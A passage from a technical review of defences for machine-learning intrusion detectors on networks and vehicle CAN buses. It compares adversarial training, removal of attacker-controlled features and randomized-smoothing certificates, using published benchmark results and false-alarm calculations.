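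Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to make the average error L as small as possible on the training data. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst altered version of each input:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input with correct label y, E is the average over the data D, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S is the norm ball.

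The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD. For each batch of training inputs, the algorithm repeats the step

δ ← Π_S( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π_S moves the result back into S if it has left. After K steps, the algorithm updates the weights to reduce the error on x + δ, and then moves on to the next batch. Each inner step runs the model forwards and backwards once, so an update costs roughly K + 1 times as much as usual. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, put the typical total at 8 to 10 times the cost of ordinary training.

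They also describe two variants that need less computation. Adversarial retraining generates adversarial examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model normally and uses adversarial examples only in the last few passes through the data.

### What goes wrong in the inner loop

For a flow record, the norm ball is the wrong choice of S. It includes many records that no attacker could produce and excludes large changes that are easy to make, such as those caused by changing a setting in a password-guessing tool. The model therefore learns to resist many impossible changes and may never train on realistic ones.

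The obvious fix is to restrict S to records that obey the validity rules, but this slows the inner loop. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per botnet example for PGD and 0.95 seconds for FENCE, which keeps related features consistent. For Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds, while an attack that edits working files took 45.3 seconds.

Categorical fields cause a different problem. When a record has TCP = 1 and UDP = 0, the gradient measures how the error would change if the connection became very slightly UDP. The model has never trained on anything in between, so the gradient is a poor predictor of how the error would change after a complete switch. The algorithm could try every legal value instead. That is easy for three protocols alone, but adding 10 connection states and 70 services gives 2,100 combinations, and each may require changes to other features.

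A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it. This matters because trees work very well on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like flow records). In a benchmark described below, XGBoost, a tree ensemble, ranked unaltered inputs better than five neural networks did on four of five datasets.

Robust training for trees changes how the algorithm chooses each threshold. Suppose a tree splits flows by whether they have fewer than 30 packets, and the attacker can add up to 10 packets but can't remove any. The attacker can then move a malicious flow with 25 packets across the threshold, but not one with 35. An ordinary algorithm scores the threshold using the flows as they are. A robust one scores it as if each flow within reach of the threshold were on whichever side causes more errors, so it tends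 to choose thresholds that few malicious flows can cross. Chen and colleagues developed a version for security that assigns different costs to raising and lowering each feature, according to elShehaby and Matrawy. Adversarial retraining also works with trees, using adversarial examples found by a search or generated with a surrogate model that has gradients.

An operator who retrains a detector every night to keep up with changing traffic needs fresh adversarial examples each time, because old ones can lose much of their effect, as in the retraining experiment described earlier. elShehaby and Matrawy took 40 to 44 minutes to generate 12,666 rule-abiding examples, or about 0.2 seconds each, so a million would take more than two days on the same equipment. A carmaker that trains a detector once avoids this repeated work, but the detector must cope with attacks people invent while the car is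 on the road.

### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built *TabularBench*, an equivalent of RobustBench for tabular data. They trained more than 200 models from five neural architectures, with and without adversarial training and with several kinds of synthetic data. Two of the five datasets are close to intrusion detection: the botnet data used to test FENCE (756 features, 360 constraints) and a set of legitimate and phishing web addresses (63 features, 14 constraints). The rest cover malware, credit scoring and survival in intensive care.

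Their attack, CAA, has two stages. The first follows the gradient for 10 steps while penalising and repairing broken constraints. The second is a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. It combines and mutates candidate records for 100 generations, keeping those that come closest to fooling the model with small, valid changes. The standard limit on the total change to a record is an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. A record that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack.

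On the botnet data, three of the five architectures needed no defence, since they detected at least 94% of botnet records under attack after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised the detection rate under attack of a fourth, VIME, from 40.8% to 94.0%. But it reduced the detection rate of the fifth, TabNet, to only 0.2%, even on unaltered botnet records.

These scores may be due largely to the small budget. FENCE succeeded 99% of the time against a detector with the same 756 features, but at a distance of 16. The two studies may scale the features differently, so the distances are not strictly comparable. Even so, it would be rash to conclude from these scores that ordinary botnet detectors are robust.

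The phishing results show larger gains but also more false positives, which the benchmark's main scores don't capture. Those scores count only malicious items, so a model that flagged everything would get 100%. The false-positive rates in this table are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates that Simonetto and colleagues report separately.

| Architecture | Phishing detected under attack, ordinary training | Phishing detected under attack, adversarial training | Legitimate addresses flagged, ordinary training | Legitimate addresses flagged, adversarial training |
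|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 6% | 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 6% | 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 7% | 8% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 5% | 59% |

The two models with the best robust scores also flag the most legitimate addresses. TabNet flags more than half of them, so its 91.8% robust score has almost no practical use. The first three models gained 20 to 48 points of robustness while their false positive rates rose by only one to three points. That is a much better tradeoff, though even this increase would cause many false alarms if most addresses are legitimate.

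Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but their results include exceptions, such as the credit-scoring version of STG, whose robustness fell from 53.6% to 12.1%. They also found that an ordinary model's score against attacks that ignored the constraints did not predict its score against attacks that obeyed them. A defender who tests only with standard PGD could therefore choose the wrong model.

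The benchmark repeats its tests with larger budgets and longer searches, but always with versions of CAA, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar kind of attack. When attacks on the phishing data were allowed ten times the usual distance, TabNet's robust score fell to 0% with adversarial training alone and stayed above 40% when the model had also trained on synthetic data.

### CANEDERLI on a vehicle bus

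*CANEDERLI* (Marchiori and Conti, 2024) tested adversarial training on CAN detectors for three cars, a Hyundai Sonata, a Kia Soul and a Chevrolet Spark. The detectors were a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. Each sorted messages into legitimate traffic and three types of attack: flooding the bus, sending random identifiers, and sending false contents under a chosen identifier. Marchiori and Conti discarded messages until all four classes were the same size.

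They altered messages with FGSM, PGD and two closely related attacks, at perturbation budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They then compared two defences. The first fine-tuned an already trained model on adversarial examples. The second, their own method, trained on each batch of unaltered messages and then on adversarial examples from all four attacks against the current model, with a budget that grew during training.

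The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among four equal classes gives about 0.25. The ranges cover the three types of model. A white-box attacker had the target model and the car's data, a grey-box attacker had one of the two, and a black-box attacker had neither.

| Training | Unaltered traffic | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
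|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99–1.00 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.25–0.44 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.37–0.56 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 |
| Their method | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.62–0.67 |

Fine-tuning made the detectors robust but useless on normal traffic, probably because it overwrote what they had learned about unaltered messages. The new method fixed this but made the detectors slightly less robust. They stayed as small and fast as before.

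The robust scores are harder to interpret. Oddly, the defended detectors did worst against the black-box attacker, who knew least. In this study, that attacker used another car's data, so the detectors also had to classify messages from a car they had never trained on. Marchiori and Conti acknowledge the difference between vehicles, but they don't report how the detectors handled unaltered messages from another car, so readers can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the change of car.

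The white-box scores may be too high. The adversarial examples appear to come from the original, undefended models, whereas a true white-box attacker would use the defended model's gradients. The tests also used the same four attack methods as the training.

An attacker probably couldn't send these messages. The detectors read the contents as individual bits. Unless later preprocessing rescaled those bits, a budget of 0.3 can change a 0 to 0.3 but not to 1, and rounding to the nearest legal value would undo every change to the contents. The attack could still alter the timing, but the study doesn't separate the effect of timing changes from that of content changes.

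### Do the training examples have to be feasible?

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on impossible examples, which take little compute to generate, can protect a model against realistic attacks. They trained botnet detectors on PGD examples, all of which broke the rules of network traffic, and then attacked the detectors with FENCE, whose examples all obeyed those rules. For comparison, they trained other detectors on FENCE examples. Perturbations in training were limited to an ℓ2 distance of 12. In the table, AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

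| Botnet | Detected under FENCE, ordinary training | Detected under FENCE, trained on PGD or FENCE | AUC, ordinary | AUC, trained on PGD | AUC, trained on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 71.9% |

Training on PGD examples protected the detectors completely against FENCE, an attack they had not trained on, and reduced ordinary performance less than training on realistic examples did. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by the direction in which the two attacks change a record. On average, the directions were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means identical). Both attacks also changed the same feature most.

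The perfect score may not reflect real robustness, though. FENCE follows gradients, so it would also fail against a model whose gradients had become uninformative. It is somewhat reassuring that VIME reached 94.0% in TabularBench against an attack that included a gradient-free search, but that attack used a much smaller perturbation distance. The Rbot detector was also barely better than chance on ordinary traffic.

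Training on PGD examples did not protect Windows malware detectors against an attack that edits working program files, because the two attacks changed the features in different directions and the PGD changes were much smaller. Before a full training run, a defender could check for this mismatch by generating a few hundred realistic examples and comparing the directions of their feature changes with those of PGD.

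Studies of attacks on actual traffic support training on realistic adversarial examples. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020) found that defences adapted from images failed against changes to live traffic because they ignored its constraints, and proposed adversarial training based on the traffic attack itself. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) generate adversarial inputs that an attacker could produce as real traffic. They found research classifiers 70.33% vulnerable to such inputs. Their method improved robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy. The improvement extended to attackers with abilities beyond those assumed in training, which is stronger evidence than a test that uses the same attack as training.

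Adversarial training can fail to improve accuracy when the test attack is quite different from the training attack. In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained an ensemble of six models on a mixture of ordinary records and PGD examples, without checking that the examples were feasible, and tested it against seven attacks. Average accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 80.9% for the same ensemble without adversarial training.

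The average combines results that differ by type of attack. The ordinary ensemble was already 92.5% accurate against gradient attacks, perhaps because four of its six members are tree models, so adversarial training could improve it only slightly. The other two attacks added random noise or a constant shift to every feature. Accuracy against them was about 52% before adversarial training and 51% after. These attacks were no more realistic than PGD, but the results show that training on one kind of change may give no protection against another.

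*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports about 2,200 experiments on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that varied the network's depth, the number of features and the activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input. The best design had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative input. Although it had no defence, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded against it at a budget of 0.5, compared with more than half against adversarially trained networks with four or five layers and 123 features. The small model trained in 8 seconds and had an F1 score of 0.995 on unaltered traffic.

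A small, fast detector is attractive for a system with a deadline, but the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is unnecessary. A fair comparison would require training the small model adversarially too. The attacks also differed in strength. If every feature can change by up to 0.5, the largest ℓ2 change is 2.7 with 30 features and 5.5 with 123.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the advantage to gradient masking, which means that ReLU's zero slopes leave the attack with less information to follow. This is the effect that RobustBench's entry rules are meant to exclude. A gradient-free search, or examples borrowed from a model with smoother gradients, might break the small network. The attacks also ignored the traffic rules. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, interpret such results sensibly, as evidence of a weakness in the model and not as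 proof that an attacker could send the traffic.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these studies balance the classes or report accuracy, which hides the main operating cost of a detector. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 99 of them. If a share π of flows is malicious, the detector catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the benign flows, then the share of alarms that are true is

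πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| False-positive rate f | Accuracy | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 7% | 93% | 70,000 | 0.14% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers accuracy by less than one point, which would hardly matter for photographs. But at one minute per alarm, the time needed to review a day's alarms grows from 18 hours to 168, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Staff would probably start ignoring the alarms, and an attacker would then not need adversarial examples to go unnoticed.

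The gain in robustness has to justify that work. If every attacker disguises their traffic and adversarial training raises detection from 50% to 99%, the detector catches 49 more malicious flows a day. If the false-positive rate also rises from 0.1% to 1%, the detector produces about 180 more false alarms for each extra detection.

In TabularBench's botnet data, only about 0.7% of records are malicious. One STG model was trained on real records and synthetic ones from a generator called CTGAN. With ordinary training, it was 99.9% accurate, and 89% of its alarms were true. With adversarial training, its accuracy fell to 93.0%, close to the average drop on CIFAR-10. It detected slightly more botnet records, 96.1% instead of 95.6%, but its false-positive rate rose from about 0.1% to 7%, so only 9% of its alarms were true.

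Adversarial training doesn't always lower the share of alarms that are true. Without synthetic data, four of the five botnet architectures kept or slightly improved that share. RLN's rose from 82% to 90%. The synthetic records seem to have caused much of the decline, since RLN's share fell to about a third with CTGAN data under either kind of training. Synthetic traffic that differs slightly from real traffic can lead a detector to flag ordinary users.

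The same calculation applies to detectors of adversarial examples. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold of their system's detector to allow 10% false positives, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day on the example network. In one of their tests, the detector caught only 2.4% of FGSM examples and 1.8% of PGD examples, although its overall ranking scores were high.

The problem is worse in a car, which has no analyst to dismiss false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages on a bus carrying 2,000 messages a second, it would raise 20 false alarms a second. A control unit couldn't safely block messages based on those alarms.

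### Removing the features an attacker controls

A defender can also leave out the features that an attacker can easily change. elShehaby and Matrawy's Perturb-ability Score rates each flow feature from 0, for one the attacker can't usefully change, to 1, for one they can change freely. It is the fifth root of the product of five numbers:

- Function: 0 if the feature is an address, port, protocol, or something else the connection needs to work, and otherwise 1.
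- Range: 1 if the feature has more than 255 possible values, falling to 0.5 for a feature with two values and 0 for a constant.
- Correlation: 0.5 + 0.5/2ⁿ, where n is the number of other features closely tied to this one.
- Access: 0 if the feature depends only on the server's replies or on other connections, 0.5 if the attacker can influence it through several of their own features, and 1 if they can change it directly or through one closely tied feature.
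- Whole-flow statistics: 0.5 for means, standard deviations and similar features that depend on many packets, and otherwise 1.

The numbers are multiplied, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The table shows four examples, assuming for illustration that each of the first two features is tied to three others.

| Feature | Numbers below 1 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between packets sent | Correlation 0.5625 | 0.89 | High |
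| Mean size of packets sent | Correlation 0.5625, whole-flow 0.5 | 0.78 | Medium |
| Smallest packet in the server's replies, tied to nothing the attacker sends | Access 0 | 0 | Low |
| Destination port | Function 0 | 0 | Low |

Features that score 0.87 or more are in the high class. A feature scores 0.87 when one of its numbers is 0.5 and the rest are 1. Of the 88 features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 are high, 19 medium and 38 low. The cut-offs are judgements, and elShehaby and Matrawy advise operators to adjust them.

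They tested two ways of using the score. The first trains a new model without the manipulable features. The second keeps the features but replaces their values with a constant, such as the training average. An operator can replace the values both during training and when the detector runs, or only when it runs, which avoids retraining. The table shows the results on MCFP, a collection of real malware and ordinary traffic, when only low-scoring features remained. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy and error rates.

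| Model | F1, all features | F1, retrained without them | F1, masked only at run time | Benign flows flagged, masked only at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 1.6% |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| Convolutional network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.5% |

Retraining without the features barely reduced performance. On UNSW-NB15 too, the neural network's F1 score fell only from 0.956 to 0.954. Masking the features at run time was much riskier. The support vector machine detected only 30.6% of malicious flows, down from 99.7%, because it relied on features that no longer varied. Recalibrating it raised its F1 score for malicious traffic to 0.82. The other three models still have high F1 scores, but on a network with a million flows a day they would raise roughly 7,000 to 25,000 false alarms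 daily.

Before the manipulable features were removed, blind padding of packets changed the support vector machine's classification of 22.5% of TCP samples and 39.4% of UDP samples, and the convolutional network's classification of 38.4% of UDP samples. The other two models already resisted padding. After the features were removed, no padding attack succeeded. Run-time masking also cut the success rates of two rule-abiding feature-space attacks on UNSW-NB15 from 19.8% and 59.7% to zero. Adversarial training on the same two attacks left success rates of 0.8% and 3.9%.

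The zeros are limited evidence of robustness. If an attack changes only features that the model no longer uses, the model's input is unchanged and it must give the same answer. The tests confirm that the score identifies the features these attacks change, but an attacker who knew about the defence would try to influence the features the model still uses.

The experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues suggests that an attacker may need to change only a few features, since attacks on five random ones succeeded almost half the time. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that their method specifically removes the features an attacker can change, rather than just reducing the number of features. That is a fair answer if the score correctly reflects what the attacker controls. The score is based on the assumption that the attacker can't control the server's replies, which makes sense when someone attacks a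 company's server, but not when an infected computer contacts a server that belongs to the attacker.

The small loss in detection may also be specific to these datasets, on which almost any set of features gives a nearly perfect score. The models kept features such as the destination's region and application. In recorded traffic, these features can reveal which machines the researchers used for the attacks, and a detector that relied on them could fail on another network.

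A defender may also choose features to reduce false alarms. *BARS* (2026) does this, assuming that attackers use known methods and don't adapt. Some of the features that best separate ordinary users from current attacks may be timings and packet sizes, which a future attacker can easily change. An operator who drops these features for robustness should therefore measure the false-positive rate on the network's own traffic before relying on the new model.

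Removing the features an attacker can manipulate helps little on a CAN bus, because the attacker controls everything about a forged message. A detector that ignored all of those features would have almost nothing left to use except the genuine unit's competing messages.

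## Randomized smoothing and what its guarantee covers

Randomized smoothing can prove that an attack will fail if its changes to the input stay within a certain size. Adversarial training and feature removal can make a detector harder to fool, but neither proves that a better attack will fail. Most later work builds on *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which presents a version for images. This method needs only the model's answers, so it works equally well with a neural network, a set of decision trees or a language model. In the deadline condition given earlier, k is the number of noisy copies of the input.

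### From a vote to a radius

Take any classifier f and an input x. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy of x and returns the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f classifies noisy copies of a flow record x as "malicious" with probability p > 1/2, and an attacker changes the record by δ. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ. If δ is small compared with the noise level σ, their distribution largely overlaps the old one, so the probability that f classifies a copy as malicious can't be very different from p.

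To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible f. Of all classifiers that label the original copies malicious with probability p, this one labels the fewest copies malicious after the change. An argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, shows that its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, so the problem is one-dimensional.

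Measured in standard deviations, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original record, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability Φ. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖₂/σ towards the boundary, so the probability of a "malicious" vote falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, a probability p of 0.9 gives a certified radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. If p is 0.5 or less, the method abstains instead of certifying a radius.

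Nobody can improve this formula without knowing more about f, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just outside R. A linear detector has this kind of boundary, so smoothing leaves its answers unchanged and certifies the distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂, which an operator could calculate directly from a single pass.

Other models must learn to classify noisy inputs well, or p will be low. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes a high p harder to reach. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs as correct at a radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% and needed more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%.

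### The cost of a larger radius

For a neural network, p is impractical to calculate exactly, so the method estimates it by counting votes. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1, because a class with probability p wins all N votes with probability pᴺ. If the operator accepts a probability of error α, the lower bound on p is the value at which pᴺ = α. The largest provable radius is therefore

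R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

The table uses σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column shows how long the 0.11-millisecond CAN detector discussed earlier would take to classify the copies one after another.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest provable radius | Time on the CAN detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 1.1 ms |
| 20 | 0.708 | 0.14 | 2.2 ms |
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.46 | 22 ms |
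| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 110 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.1 s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 11 s |

Going from 200 votes to 100,000 takes 500 times as much computation and roughly doubles the radius. Fewer than ten votes are too few to certify any radius at this error level. The 12 passes that SecCAN might manage with a faster clock would certify a radius of at most 0.04. Votes for another class reduce the radius further. If 10 of 200 votes go to another class, the radius falls from 0.46 to about 0.30.

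*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) aims to reduce the number of samples needed. However, a method that only counts votes can't exceed the limits in the table at the same confidence, so a larger reduction must come from extra information or assumptions about the model.

### Predicting without certifying

A system doesn't have to calculate a radius for every input. Cohen and colleagues also describe a procedure that takes less computation. It returns the leading class if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be chance, and otherwise abstains. With two classes and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 18 of 20 votes, or 67 of 100.

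On ImageNet, predicting a photograph's class from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while certifying a photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure classified 65% of photographs correctly. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

The smoothed classifier is still robust within some radius of each input, but the size of that radius is unknown. An operator could certify a sample of recorded traffic overnight and find that, say, 70% of records have a radius of at least 0.2. During the day the detector could use 20 or 100 votes per record, but nobody would know whether a particular record's radius was at least 0.2.

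Taking fewer votes also makes it easier for attackers to cause abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than R can leave the correct class with barely more than half the votes, so the procedure usually abstains. The guarantee still holds, but the system gets no classification. With σ = 0.25, frequent abstentions can begin about 0.11 inside the true radius with 100 votes and about 0.32 inside it with 20.

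### Noise only on the features an attacker sets

Standard smoothing adds noise to every feature, including those a remote attacker can't set. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to features the attacker can control directly. The standard proof still holds unchanged for attacks that alter only those features.

Li's detectors are two 8-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Software turns each flow record into a text description, and the model replies with a class such as "Normal" or "DoS". Li used three datasets: CIC-IDS-2018 (14 of 25 features are controllable), HIKARI-2021 (25 of 82) and RT-IoT2022 (27 of 83). Each certificate used 20 runs to pick a class and 200 more to bound its probability, with α = 0.001.

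The main score is certified accuracy, the share of records that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a radius of at least 0.05. On the first two datasets, models trained without noisy records scored 14% to 57%. After Li added two noisy copies of every training record, the models scored 68% to 100%.

The most striking result is for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018. Standard smoothing, which adds noise to every feature, abstained on 68% of records and had a certified accuracy of 4%. Adding noise only to controllable features reduced abstentions to 8% and raised certified accuracy to 76%. But the model had been trained with noise only on the controllable features, so standard smoothing added noise to features that had none during training. Li also ran a fairer comparison, training the rival models with noise on every feature. The table shows certified accuracy with two and four noisy copies per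 training record.

| Dataset and model | Controllable features, 2 copies | Every feature, 2 copies | Controllable features, 4 copies | Every feature, 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
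| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

With two copies, the gain on CIC-IDS-2018 shrinks to between 4 and 19 points. On HIKARI-2021, targeted noise scores 17 points lower than the other method with LLaMA3 and about the same with Qwen3. On RT-IoT2022, it performs badly with two copies but comes out ahead with four. When the better version of each method is compared on that dataset, targeted noise leads by 9 points with both models. Li tested only 40 records per class (8 for one rare class) and trained each model once, so gaps of a few points mean little.

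Li also tested whether it matters which features receive the noise. Li took the models trained with noise on every feature and certified them with noise on the controllable features, then on random sets of the same size. Average certified accuracy was 70.0% for the controllable features and 72.0% for the random ones, so the choice of features had little effect on the score. Li's remaining argument for choosing the controllable features is that the choice determines what the certificate covers. This is a good argument, because a defender would have little use for a guarantee against changes to random features.

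These scores also give normal traffic the same weight as each type of attack. Li's averages for the malicious classes imply that LLaMA3 certified about 60% of normal CIC-IDS-2018 records correctly, and Qwen3 about 50%. The remaining normal records got a wrong label, no certificate or a very small radius. On a network with a million flows a day, most of them normal, these rates would leave hundreds of thousands of flows without a useful guarantee.

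Li states that 200 passes per query rule out real-time use. Certifying one dataset with one model at three noise levels took one to two hours on a large graphics card, or roughly 7 to 20 seconds per record at each level. The conclusion is right for these models, but more because of their size than because of smoothing. XGBoost, which runs far faster, reached 74% certified accuracy on RT-IoT2022 without noisy training data, close to LLaMA3's best score of 76%.

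A majority vote over a few noisy copies of an input may also be useful without a certificate. Li used 20 copies per vote and attacked the detectors with records designed to fool an XGBoost surrogate. On CIC-IDS-2018, 8.6% of the attacks succeeded, 7 to 11 percentage points fewer than without smoothing. Li did not adapt the attacks to the smoothing, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

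### What fits inside the radius

A certificate measures the total change in the ℓ2 norm, but Li's threat model limits the change to each feature separately. If an attacker can change each of 14 features by up to 0.05, the largest total change is

0.05 × √14 = 0.187.

At that radius, certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 was 69% for LLaMA3 and 55% for Qwen3. On the other datasets it ranged from 65% to 100%, using four noisy copies for RT-IoT2022.

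The same threat model includes budgets of 0.15 and 0.30 per feature, which correspond to radii of 0.56 and 1.12 over 14 features. Both exceed 0.46, the largest radius that 200 votes can certify at σ = 0.25, so no record can be certified against either budget at that setting. Increasing σ to 1 raises the limit to 1.83, but LLaMA3's median radius on CIC-IDS-2018 was then 0.96, still below the 1.12 needed for the larger budget.

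Flags cause a more basic problem. PSH is a one-bit TCP flag that tells the receiver to pass data on promptly, and an attacker can usually switch it on or off without harming an attack. If its value goes from 0 to 1, the record moves a distance of 1, well outside the radius of 0.46. On Li's scale, one packet is at most 0.0001. The certificate can therefore cover the addition of 4,500 packets but not a change to one flag. (Li also mentions dividing features by their standard deviation. That would make the flip at least 2, since a value that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5.)

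Li argues that TCP flags make the guarantee conservative, because the main results use radii of 0.05 to 0.15 and a change that small can't push a flag past the rounding point of 0.5. This is correct for an attacker who stays within the radius, but a real attacker has no reason to, and Li's own list includes TCP flags among the features an attacker can set precisely.

Certifying a flag flip with σ = 0.25 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. With σ = 1, 200 are more than enough, and Qwen3 reached the maximum radius of 1.83 on at least half of the HIKARI-2021 records it certified. But noise that strong nearly erases the controllable features, so the model was probably relying on the other 57 features. If so, an operator could get much of the same protection by removing the controllable features and running the model once.

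Flags are better smoothed with a different kind of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that smoothing doesn't require Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise flips a flag in one-fifth of the copies. If an attacker flips the flag before the noise is applied, it ends up reversed in four-fifths of them. In the worst case, every vote against "malicious" came from copies with a reversed flag, so the share of those votes quadruples. A class with more than 87.5% of the vote therefore survives the flip, because the opposing share starts below 12.5% and stays below 50%. Proving that a class exceeds this threshold takes only 52 unanimous votes.

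This simple calculation assumes that the attacker changes nothing else. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a single certificate for joint changes to discrete and continuous inputs, as needed for a flow record. Li leaves such a certificate for future work.

Using different noise for flags wouldn't solve the problem of side-effect features. Li's theorem requires every feature outside the controllable set to stay exactly the same, so the certificate no longer covers a record once a side effect changes one of them, even slightly. Standard smoothing adds noise to every feature, so it does cover such changes if the total change stays within the radius. Li gives this advantage little weight in the comparison.

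### Certificates made for traffic

*BARS*, a 2023 certification method for traffic detectors and not the 2026 feature-selection method of the same name, gives each feature its own amount of noise. An algorithm adjusts the noise until the noisy copies lie close to the model's decision boundary. If feature i gets noise scaled by wᵢ, the certified region changes from a ball to an ellipsoid that reaches further along some features than others:

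√Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ r.

Here r is the radius that ordinary smoothing would give with unscaled noise. Another version uses other distributions instead of the Gaussian and generally gives larger regions.

The researchers tested three detectors. Kitsune evaluates packets with a set of autoencoders, CADE detects new types of traffic, and ACID sorts traffic into known classes. With 10,000 noisy copies per input, the mean certified radius for Kitsune on one dataset rose from 0.20 with plain smoothing to 0.42 with *BARS*. For benign traffic in CADE, the mean radius rose from 0.009 to 0.023.

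These means are taken over all the features, so they can hide features with a much smaller radius. For one type of flood in ACID, the mean was 0.19, but the radius was only 0.05 for the size of the sender's initial data window and 0.09 for the longest gap between packets sent, both of which an attacker controls. Retraining ACID with *BARS* noise also had mixed results against attacks that could change every feature by up to 0.2. On password-guessing records, PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 40%, but the success rate of a blind attack, which uses precomputed changes, fell only to 85%.

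Flow statistics may be a poor way to measure the size of some attacks. Inserting one dummy packet shifts every later packet along by one, which can greatly change a list of packet sizes even though the attacker did very little. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates noisy copies using the attacker's own operations (padding, delays and inserted packets) and certifies against combinations of all three. This accounts for what the attacker did more directly than adding noise to the finished statistics. The paper reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic-analysis models and two datasets.

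### Certificates without random votes

Deterministic methods need no votes. Interval bound propagation replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. As a small example, take a detector with the score

1 + 0.4 × (PSH flag) − 2 × (scaled packet count),

where a positive score means "malicious". The password-guessing record had a scaled packet count of 0.117. Let the attacker raise it to 0.217 and set the flag to either value. The lowest possible score is 1 + 0 − 0.434 = 0.566, so no allowed change can hide the attack.

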